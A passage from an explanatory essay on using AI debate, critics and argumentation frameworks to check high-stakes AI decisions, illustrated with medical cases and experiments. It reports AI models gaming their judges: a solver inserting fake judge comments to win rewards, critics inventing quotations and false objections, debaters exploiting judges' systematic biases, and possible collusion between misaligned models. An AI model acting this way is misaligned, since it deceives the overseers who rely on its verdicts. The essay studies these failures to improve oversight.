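One example is the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50. An argument with 99 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 99. The bound covers errors that occur together, so it doesn't require the studies to be independent.

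The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can find an argument with a low ρ and can answer every subclaim in it. If she can't, she may lose although she is right. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much grows eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so the rounds have to stay small. Finally, the protection against a false argument holds only on average over many questions. (A revision in July 2026 also corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of ρ.)

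A guarantee that holds on average is good enough for training, where a few wrong verdicts among thousands do little harm, but a patient needs it to hold in their own case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) provides this stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument has too high a ρ, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on the form of the argument.

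If Alice's claim is false, each pick selects a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, one debate catches her with probability at least 1/64, and about 300 repetitions catch her with 99% probability. With 99 studies at each level, searching the whole argument would require checking 970,299 items. Li and colleagues also prove that honest play is each side's best policy whatever the other does, and that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

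An emergency department cannot hold 300 debates about one patient, so the result is more useful as a rule for designing arguments. In an argument with a high ρ, a single hidden error could be anywhere, so a supervisor has good reason to reject the argument without looking for the error.

### The flaw can be shown in a few steps

Even a flaw that the critic has found is no use if the supervisor can't follow the demonstration. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their method is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from the ones it uses. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the few values at that location. For a calculation of *s* elementary steps, the number of bits the judge needs is at most

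log₂ *s* + 3.

The judge therefore reads about 23 bits for a calculation of a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge needs only logarithmic effort for any problem that debate can solve efficiently.

The figure of 23 bits understates the work involved. Alice still has to write out the million steps, and the result assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard a question is to answer. "Does this difference in blood pressure point to a torn aorta?" has a one-bit answer, but it takes years of training to give it.

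The number of judgments needed rises steeply when the judge's answers vary from one occasion to the next, as people's do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets out a version of doubly-efficient debate for such a judge. This version assumes that small shifts in the judge's answers shift the final result by at most *K* times as much. When Bob disputes a step, the protocol collects 192 × *d*² × log 100 independent judgments of that step, where *d* is 150 × *K*, rounded up. For *K* = 1 that is about 20 million judgments. Proofs of this kind are seldom written to keep the constants small, and a practical version might need far fewer judgments, but a number that counts as "few queries" in a theorem can still be more than any hospital could supply.

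An argument can be unfamiliar to the judge as well as long. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof of several thousand pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice has to say where the first mistake is, so she cannot switch to another objection each time Bob answers one. The debate narrows to a single inference, and the judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and they leave open whether people can judge this way.

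Pieces of medical evidence can be correlated, a difficulty that formal proofs don't have. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that debate has no good way to combine such evidence. In the invented case, three signs of a heart attack might all come from one badly attached electrode. Each sign would survive a challenge if the judge looked only at the tracing, and no one would notice that they shared a cause until the debate turned to the electrode.

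### The judge's errors are not systematic

Repetition can reduce random mistakes by the judge, but systematic mistakes are worse because a player can learn what they are. If the doctor always dismisses a certain pattern on a heart tracing, a player with a false case gains by steering every debate towards that pattern. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize that work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, writing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

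A low overall error rate does little to protect against a player who can choose where the debate ends. If a judge is wrong on 1% of questions and a player can steer the debate to any of 100 unrelated final questions, the chance that the judge is wrong on at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An honest opponent can try to steer away from such a question, but the theorems described so far don't cover this because they assume the judge's answers are correct.

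Exposing a flaw in an argument helps only if the judge recognises it, and people have predictable weaknesses as judges. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes instead of by its logic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that even trained judges rely too much on the first figure they hear and make errors in statistical reasoning.

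*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a protocol for a judge who gets at most a small share ε of questions wrong, when nobody knows which ones. Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, may overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total. With perfect players, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any errors on that scale, so a false claim can't win by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

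The main weakness, which the post identifies, is that ε has to be a share of some particular collection of questions. A doctor may be wrong on 1% of the questions that come up in ordinary practice, but trained debaters could end up on strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A reader's comment adds that if Bob can choose his set after learning what the debate is about, he can use the whole allowance on that topic. Aortic tears account for far less than 1% of medical questions, so he could overwrite every answer that bears on them, and an honest Alice could never establish that a patient has one.

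Estimating ε is also hard, because the interesting questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of these questions and to treat their verdicts as the standard.

The other proposed remedy is a jury of diverse judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that this could reduce judge hacking, since an argument tuned to one person's bias may fail with the next. They also predict that if the judges share a bias, adding more of them won't remove the error. A hospital that filled its jury with doctors who had all trained on the same textbook, or with copies of one AI model, would have no more reason to assume its judges were independent than it had to assume its machines were.

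## Weighing arguments by calculation, and whether they explain the black box

A fixed rule can also decide between opposing arguments. Unlike a jury, it always gives the same verdict on the same arguments, and anyone can check how it reached that verdict. An arbitrator that used such a rule would weigh reasons instead of only comparing outputs.

The standard starting point is Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. What the arguments actually claim plays no part in the theory, which rests on these definitions:

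- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and each of its members is acceptable with respect to it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments acceptable with respect to it.

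The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts with the empty set. It first adds the arguments that are acceptable with respect to that set, which are the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds the arguments that are acceptable with respect to the new set, and repeats this step until the set stops changing.

### A treatment decision with four arguments

The patient from the earlier example has a torn aorta, which the primary system mistook for a heart attack. Suppose the debate about her treatment produces these arguments:

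| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A. Start blood thinners, because the heart tracing fits a heart attack. | None |
| B. Withhold blood thinners, because the blood pressure is much lower in the left arm, which suggests a torn aorta. | A |
| C. The difference isn't real, because the cuff on the left arm was too large and made the reading too low. | B |
| D. A second reading shows the same difference. | C |

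1. Nothing attacks D, so D enters first.
2. Only C attacks B, and D attacks C, so B enters.
3. Only B attacks A, and neither B nor D attacks B, so A stays out. C stays out because nothing attacks D.

The grounded extension is {B, D}, and the verdict is to withhold blood thinners.

Now suppose the second reading used the same cuff. C is then a reason to distrust D, which adds an attack from C to D. Every argument now has an attacker, so the first step adds nothing and the grounded extension is empty. The verdict was "withhold", but now there is none, so the arbitrator should call the doctor.

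The framework still gives the doctor two coherent cases, {B, D} and {A, C}. Both sets are admissible, and adding any more arguments to either would make it inadmissible. Dung calls such sets preferred extensions. A reading with the right cuff would decide between the two cases.

The main weakness is that the rule accounts only for objections that someone has already found, so an argument with no attacker enters the grounded extension whether or not it is true. If a language model had invented the second reading and nobody had objected, the original verdict would have been based on a fabrication.

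Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, use the grounded extension to sort conflicting evidence from the web. One model finds passages that contradict each other, another scores their credibility, and the more credible passage attacks the less credible one. A language model then answers the question using the passages, the scores and the grounded extension. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but according to the article beneath it, vomiting had torn the oesophagus. Given only the passages, the language model wrongly answered yes. The article had a higher credibility score than the headline (0.62 against 0.40), and the model correctly answered no when it was also given the scores and the grounded extension.

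This method raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on one set of questions, but applying it throughout lowered accuracy on two others. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained all the evidence in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so in those cases the calculation did not change which evidence counted.

### Arguments with strengths

In Dung's framework, an argument is either accepted or not, and arguments can only attack each other. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework adds support and gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for its strength before any attacks or support are counted. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model write one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for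 and against each of those. The model then scores every argument, and a formula combines the scores.

If *b* is the claim's base score, *s* the strength of its support and *t* the strength of the attack on it, the formula is

strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *t*) when support is at least as strong,

strength = *b* − *b* × (*t* − *s*) when the attack is stronger.

A claim with a strength above 0.5 counts as true. Suppose the claim is that a patient should get blood thinners, with a neutral base score of 0.5, support of 0.8 and an attack of 0.6. Its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, where 0.2 is the support minus the attack, so the verdict is to treat. A doctor who thinks the attack deserves 0.9 can change its score, lowering the claim's strength to 0.45 and reversing the verdict. Freedman and colleagues call this contestability, and they prove that strengthening an argument against a claim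 never makes the claim stronger.

When several arguments attack the same claim, their combined strength is 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…, where each *v* is the strength of one argument. Two objections of 0.6 count as 0.84, enough to reverse the original verdict without input from the doctor. This is reasonable if the objections are separate, but not if the second restates the first. Freedman and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by allowing only one argument on each side of any point.

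They tested the method on several kinds of claim, including 500 drawn from medical exam questions, half of them true. These are the results for two OpenAI models of the time:

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 74% | 85% |
| Reasoning step by step, then answering | 72% | 85% |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 71% | 82% |
| Arguments, with a neutral base score | 62–65% | 74–76% |
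| Arguments, with the model's confidence as base score | 71% | 80–83% |

The arguments added very little accuracy. GPT-4o's stated confidence alone got 82% of the claims right. Using that confidence as the base score and adding one argument on each side gave 83%, and the deeper version gave 80%. With a neutral base score, where the result depended only on the arguments, accuracy was much lower. Freedman and colleagues argue that the benefit is instead a decision that people can inspect and correct.

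A newer comparison, by Han and colleagues, is less favourable. They had models predict the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar disputes from transcripts. Direct prompting was right 74.4% of the time, and argumentative language models about 65%. Han and colleagues' own version builds arguments around the people in the transcript and uses another model's probability as the base score. It was right 78.4% of the time, but the other model alone was right 77.0% of the time. When that model was at least 80% confident, weighing arguments corrected 25 of its wrong answers and changed 33 right ones to wrong. The gains came mainly when it was unsure, which is some reason to use arguments only in doubtful cases.

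The calculation itself seemed to help, since a language model that read the same arguments and gave its own verdict was right only 73.9% of the time. But much of this task was predicting who would persuade an audience or a court, and the more persuasive argument for a treatment may not be the better one.

The method can also leave a case undecided. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a system that labels a claim "true", "false" or "uncertain" based on its final strength. An arbitrator could send the uncertain cases to the supervisor.

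### Recommending treatment for a brain tumour

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use weighted arguments to assess treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. In their system, ArgEval, a language model reads four clinical guidelines in advance and writes arguments for and against each of nine treatments, along with the conditions under which each argument applies. For a new patient, the model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location. A program then drops the arguments that don't apply and calculates a score for each treatment.

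The test used 360 invented patients, and an oncologist helped write the rules that determined the right answers. With one language model, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the answers, compared with 86.3% when the model scored the treatments directly. With another, the best version matched 84.9% and the worst only 44.3%, compared with 87.8% for direct scoring. The marking was also lenient, because a score of exactly 0.5 seems to count as correct whether the right answer is "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", and the best versions give that score to any treatment with no applicable arguments. A separate measure of how well the system ranks treatments is therefore a useful check. The best version scored 0.977 out of a possible 1 on that measure, and the model alone scored 0.953.

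More unusually, a correction in ArgEval carries over to later patients. In one case, the system ranked surgery and an unsuitable course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. Dejl and colleagues adjusted the scores of the radiotherapy arguments and reworded two descriptions so that the system would account for the risks of operating on a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. These edits raised the match rate across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. The patients differed in only five characteristics, so a correction for one was likely to suit many others, but a mistaken edit would affect just as many.

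### Car components that give reasons

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin's 2020 doctoral thesis at MIT, sets up an argument between the parts of a single machine. Each part has a monitor that checks whether the part's output is reasonable and gives a reason. A synthesizer then reconciles these reasons and produces a tree of arguments, which an investigator can search for the reasons supporting a decision.

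Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* works through a simulation of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. About six seconds before impact, the monitors give these judgments:

- Vision: the labels for one object keep switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. No commonsense rule connects the three, so the output is unreasonable.
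- Lidar, which measures distance with laser light: there is a large moving object ahead. The output is reasonable, and the car should avoid the object.
- Tactics, which covers braking, steering and power: the car has been moving fast and straight for ten seconds. The output is reasonable, and the car should proceed.

Lidar and tactics are both reasonable but recommend opposite actions. The synthesizer settles this with a ranked list of priorities: passenger safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. Under its safety rule, any large, nearby, moving object is a threat. The object the lidar detected fits that description, so the synthesizer accepts the lidar's output, discounts the vision system's and recommends veering and slowing down.

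Gilpin wrote the rules by hand and, because the accident data were not public, generated the sensor logs in a simulator. The example therefore shows how the method works, but not how often it would be right on the road. The rules can also be too narrow. For example, a lorry blocking the road would not count as a threat if it wasn't moving. Gilpin acknowledges that two reasonable explanations may conflict and suggests simulating what would follow from each.

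Gilpin's talk *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* gives another example, in which a truck is carrying traffic lights that a vision system could mistake for working signals. The explanation is that the lights are unlit and move at the same speed as the truck, so the car shouldn't stop for them.

These monitors need each component's output, so a buyer could not add them to a product that provides only its final steering command. Even with access to those outputs, a monitor explains only why one is suspicious. The vision monitor can show that "vehicle" and "bicycle" don't belong together, but not why the network kept switching between them.

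### Arguments about a decision and explanations of a mechanism

A critic's argument likewise gives reasons to think an output is right or wrong, without describing the computation that produced it. For example, a critic might object to a diagnosis of "heart attack" because the patient's blood pressure differs between the arms. That objection would be just as strong if the primary system had picked the diagnosis at random.

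Freedman and colleagues call their weighted arguments faithful explanations. They are faithful in a narrow sense, because anyone can check the formula that turns the arguments and their scores into a verdict. But a language model produced those arguments and scores, and the formula doesn't show why the model scored one argument 0.8 and another 0.6. If such a system checks a separate primary system, its arguments explain its own verdict, not the primary system's.

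Asking the primary system for its own reasons may not help either. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a language model's explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Dejl and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had affected their answers.

One response is that the supervisor doesn't need to know how the primary works. In *A Beautiful Mind*, the physician Koon (2025) criticises tools that make a recommendation and then defend it, because explaining how an AI system decided doesn't necessarily help a person to decide. Koon prefers tools that gather evidence for and against the options the person is considering. For example, a doctor with a patient in pain needs to know whether blood thinners are safe, and knowing how a neural network works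 is of little help with that.

Zhang and colleagues develop this position mathematically and call it "verifiability without transparency". A person questions a language model about a claim and accepts the claim only after it passes enough small checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. For example, a quick random test can check whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. A wrong result passes the test at most half the time, so it passes five such tests at most about 3% of the time. The person can therefore check the result without learning how the model did the multiplication.

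Their theory also allows for human mistakes. If the person gets one check in ten wrong, a false result could pass all five checks up to 5% of the time, while a true one would pass only 59% of the time. More checks would let fewer false results through but reject more true ones.

This guarantee is hard to apply to medicine because it requires knowing how often a false claim could pass each check, and nobody knows that for most diagnoses. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations on difficult exam questions, a second language model checked the answers. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

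The opposing view is that outside checks miss the most important errors, which are the ones both systems share. Suppose two systems diagnose pneumonia from chest scans, and both have learned that images from portable scanners usually come from very sick patients. When a patient with healthy lungs has a portable scan, both systems diagnose pneumonia and the arbitrator registers agreement. A critic might cite a faint shadow as evidence for the diagnosis, and it would not mention the scanner. An engineer who could trace the computation inside either system might find the problem before it harmed anyone.

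The example shows that comparing the two systems isn't enough, but it doesn't show that someone has to look inside them. A hospital could crop the scanner's mark out of some images and see whether the diagnoses changed. This test needs only the systems' outputs. A fact that neither system supplied can also expose a shared error. For example, measuring the blood pressure in both arms again could point to a torn aorta even if every system had missed it.

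It is hard to know when to make such checks. Nobody orders another measurement when the systems agree, or crops out the scanner's mark without first suspecting it. An engineer might learn what to suspect by looking inside the black box, if the manufacturer allows it. The random sample of agreed cases described earlier would show how often both systems are wrong, but not necessarily why.

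## Experiments with AI critics, debaters and judges

Theorems about debate assume perfect players, so experiments are needed to show what real models achieve. In most of these experiments the judge is also a language model, because a model can read thousands of debates cheaply. A working check could use such a judge as the arbitrator that decides which of the primary system's answers a person should review. Researchers usually make the judge weaker than the debaters, to imitate a person overseeing a system that is better at the task.

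### When the judge can't see the evidence

An early success came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each copy argued for a different answer over three rounds. The judge saw only the arguments and quotations, not the story, and a program marked the quotations that really came from it.

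Judges that saw only the question got 48% right, about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 54% with a consultant, which argued unopposed and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. It rose to 76% with two debaters. Judges that could read the story got 92.5% right. When debaters and consultants wrote several drafts and used the most persuasive one, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancy.

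The result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. But a doctor who can open the patient's record doesn't need debaters to quote it, so for an argued check it matters more whether debate helps a judge who can read everything the debaters can.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, some of which came with an article hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the article was hidden, and even then judges did best when they read the article themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped one of the four judges and made no detectable difference to another. The weakest judge and the strongest,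 which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues also had a model argue for the answer it would have given anyway, either unopposed or against an opponent that had to disagree. Unopposed, the model was about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges were much better at spotting its wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones, so the net effect depends on how often the model errs. On the hidden-article questions, where the model chose the right answer 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. If a primary system were right 99.9% of the time, always assigning it an opponent would reduce judges' accuracy even more.

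### A critic that is free to agree

The format closest to an argued check comes from Elasky and colleagues, who use a free critic. The procedure is:

1. A proposer answers a question.
2. A critic reads the answer, agrees or disagrees, and gives its reasons.
3. The two exchange further speeches.
4. A weaker judge, which has seen the question, the answer and the speeches, rules the answer right or wrong.

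They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. One task consisted of 976 competitive-programming problems, where a program is right if it passes hidden tests. The other was ARC-AGI-2, 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same company.

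The main measure is macro-F1. For a given class of answers, here right ones or wrong ones,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. It penalises a judge that approves nearly everything. On the puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 answered, a judge that approved every answer would be right 60.8% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

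The published error rates for the pair of Gemini models show how the measure works. The proposer was right on 75 of the 120 puzzles and wrong on 45. Without a critic, the judge rejected 23 of the wrong answers, approved the other 22, and rejected one right answer. F1 is therefore 46 / (46 + 22 + 1) = 0.667 for wrong answers and 148 / (148 + 1 + 22) = 0.865 for right ones, with an average of 0.766. With the critic, the judge rejected 35 of the wrong answers and no right ones. This raises F1 to 0.875 for wrong answers and 0.938 for right ones, and the average rises 14 points to 0.906.

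These are the results for all five pairings. Each error rate is the share of all answers that the judge or the critic misjudged, rounded to a whole number.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge's error without critic | Judge's error with critic | Critic's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 19% | 8% | 9% |
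| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 30% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 24% | 22% | 24% |

The last two differences in macro-F1 are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. It fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, because the judge did better without the critic and about the same with it. The gains in the three successful pairings therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

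Nearly all of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of all cases in which the judge approved a wrong answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share in which it rejected a right answer changed by less than two points. This kind of improvement is more useful in a life-critical check, because a wrong answer that the judge approves goes ahead without review.

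The speeches after the critic's opening statement added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the answer and the opening statement gave the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. Dropping the later speeches also saves time and money. For example, it cuts the estimated cost of checking an Opus answer from $1.55 to $0.76. The judge's verdict alone still took roughly two to nine minutes per problem in these pairings, which might be acceptable in a hospital but is too slow for a moving car.

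### Why the critic helped only some judges

The split fits Elasky and colleagues' two conditions for a useful critic, which are that the critic has an advantage over the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. To test for the advantage, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge that sees only the question and the answer. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic scored slightly lower than the judge. In the smaller Qwen pairing, it scored only 0.7 points higher, so the judge had almost nothing to gain from it. A common argument for AI critics is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking was easier for the models in all five pairings, including the two where the critic didn't help, so that alone doesn't make a critic useful.

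Elasky and colleagues also rejudged the larger Qwen pair's debates, replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the speeches. The gain from the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge assessed answers much better than the old one when unaided, but no better when both had the critic's help. An operator who can afford a better judge may therefore get most of the benefit without a critic.

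Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model review transcripts to find out whether judges did any checking of their own. In the successful pairings, the judge had done some checking in at least 88% of its correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The rate fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one in the gpt-oss pairing, and from 67% to 53% in the smaller Qwen pairing. The judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Weak models may be poor judges of debate more generally, since Carro and colleagues report that people corrected their judgments through debate while weaker AI models did not.

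One transcript shows how a critic can change a judge's verdict. The task was to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. For three points, it would accept totals of 3 and 4, which are impossible. Without a critic, the judge checked the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge devised a new test, which the program failed, and rejected the answer.

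In the other transcript, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table showing a special case for zero that the program did not contain, and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

Critics also invent faults. In one case, a critic worked through a correct program by hand, left out a step and got the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic made the same mistake again. Critics objected to correct answers in 3% to 11% of the programming cases but in less than 2% of the puzzles, where a false objection is easier to expose.

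### How far the explanation can be trusted

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no useful advantage and the judge also stopped checking. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good critic would help a careless judge, or whether a mediocre critic would help a careful one.

The successful judges also may not have checked as carefully as the reviews suggest. The reported checking rates cover only correct verdicts, and no human confirmed the AI reviewer's labels. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics tend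 to err on hard questions. But the researchers conclude that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite being instructed to verify the answer themselves.

The last column of the table fits this explanation. In the three successful pairings, the judge with a critic was about as accurate as the critic alone. An operator could have got nearly the same accuracy by acting on the critic's verdict alone. A judge adds safety only if it can recognise when the critic has raised a bad objection or endorsed a wrong answer.

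The Gemini critic agreed with 10 of the proposer's 45 wrong answers. In the argued version, these are the shared errors that go undetected. The critic was a copy of the proposer. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a critic from another model family would have missed fewer errors, but these experiments did not include one.

The post also includes mathematics problems, on which debate beat consultancy for two of three pairings. One of those gains is misleading because the critic only undid the harm from the proposer's defence. With gpt-oss, macro-F1 was 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer, 0.682 when it read the proposer's defence, and 0.746 when it read a debate. For a primary system that outputs a diagnosis and no defence, the fair comparison is between debate and a judge that sees only the answer. Debate also beat this stricter baseline for the three successful pairings in the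 table, by 15 to 19 points.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split between "right" and "wrong", as they tend to be in debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose in the three pairings, by 8 to 11 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that a program can mark every answer in these tasks. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether the results carry over to questions that can't be marked this way, which include most medical judgments.

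### Training models through debate

Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models, which was its original purpose. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters had practised against themselves. That experiment, like Khan and colleagues', used questions about a text.

Newer experiments test whether a critic can prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks from its judge without doing the task well. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated this process without training a model. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer, then favoured the answers that the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this lowered the accuracy of the selected answers, but not when the judge saw a critique of each answer. Also selecting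 the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A smaller model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

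Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert text made to look like a comment from the judge or an opponent, and nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The judge's verdicts also remained reliable for much longer with a critic.

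The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues required critiques of 50 to 150 words. The critic still went from often conceding that a solution was right to rarely doing so, even though one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. A rebuttal from the solver made this judge more reliable, though it had made no difference with the standard one.

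Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. Debate training also made the solver more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse as training went on. A solver can apparently keep improving while the critic misleads the judge, perhaps because a correct solution is still harder to attack than a wrong one.

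That is a warning for anyone using a critic to check decisions as they are made. In a post with the same title as the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training only the solver's first answer matters, and they discard the critic's part. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. If the critic lies but the solver learns to answer well, the method has worked as intended, but a doctor who acts on the critic's objections needs them to be true. A critic that nearly always objects is also useless as an alarm, like the assigned opponent described earlier.

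Training results therefore show mainly that debate can produce a better primary system. They also give some indirect support for using a critic as a check, since the critic helped the judge resist a solver that was learning to persuade it. But that critic was trained alongside the solver, and in preliminary trials fixed critics gave no improvement. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an unoptimised critic was enough. A hospital that buys a critic to check another company's product would be using a fixed critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training models through debate first, then occasionally running full debates during deployment to catch bad behaviour. They warn that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

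### What to measure before deployment

A critic can recognise a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key, the critics learned to classify solutions well but were slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. A designer therefore needs to test both the critic alone and the judge with the critic's help. Elasky and colleagues recommend doing this on a small sample of cases like those the system will face, and using a critic only where it has a clear advantage.

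Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past scans with confirmed diagnoses, and the primary system got 100 of them wrong. The hospital runs three tests on the same scans:

| Who assesses the primary's diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses caught (of 100) | Right diagnoses rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 50 | 45 |
| Critic alone | 75 | 45 |
| Judge with the critic's reasons | 73 | 43 |

The critic catches 25 more errors than the judge without raising more false alarms, and the judge gains nearly all of that advantage when it reads the critic's reasons. But the table would look much the same if the judge were just copying the critic. To test for copying, the hospital takes 60 scans that the primary diagnosed correctly and the judge had approved, and attaches a false objection to each, such as a description of a shadow that isn't there. If the judge then rejects 5 of the 60 diagnoses, it is checking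 the objections against the scans, but if it rejects 50, it is repeating them, and the hospital should treat the critic's verdict as its only check.

The hospital can also do the reverse with scans the primary got wrong, attaching a fluent statement that the diagnosis is correct. This shows whether the judge can still catch an error the critic missed.

A hospital might struggle to collect the 100 errors that the example assumes. If the primary system were wrong once in 1,000 cases, finding that many would take about 100,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital could plant errors instead, as Song did with code and documents, but a critic that finds planted errors may miss the ones the primary system makes on its own.

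## The human who decides the disputed case

Premises 4 and 5 are that the supervisor decides disputed cases better than the primary system does, and better still after reading reasons for and against the system's answer. Neither premise can be taken for granted. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

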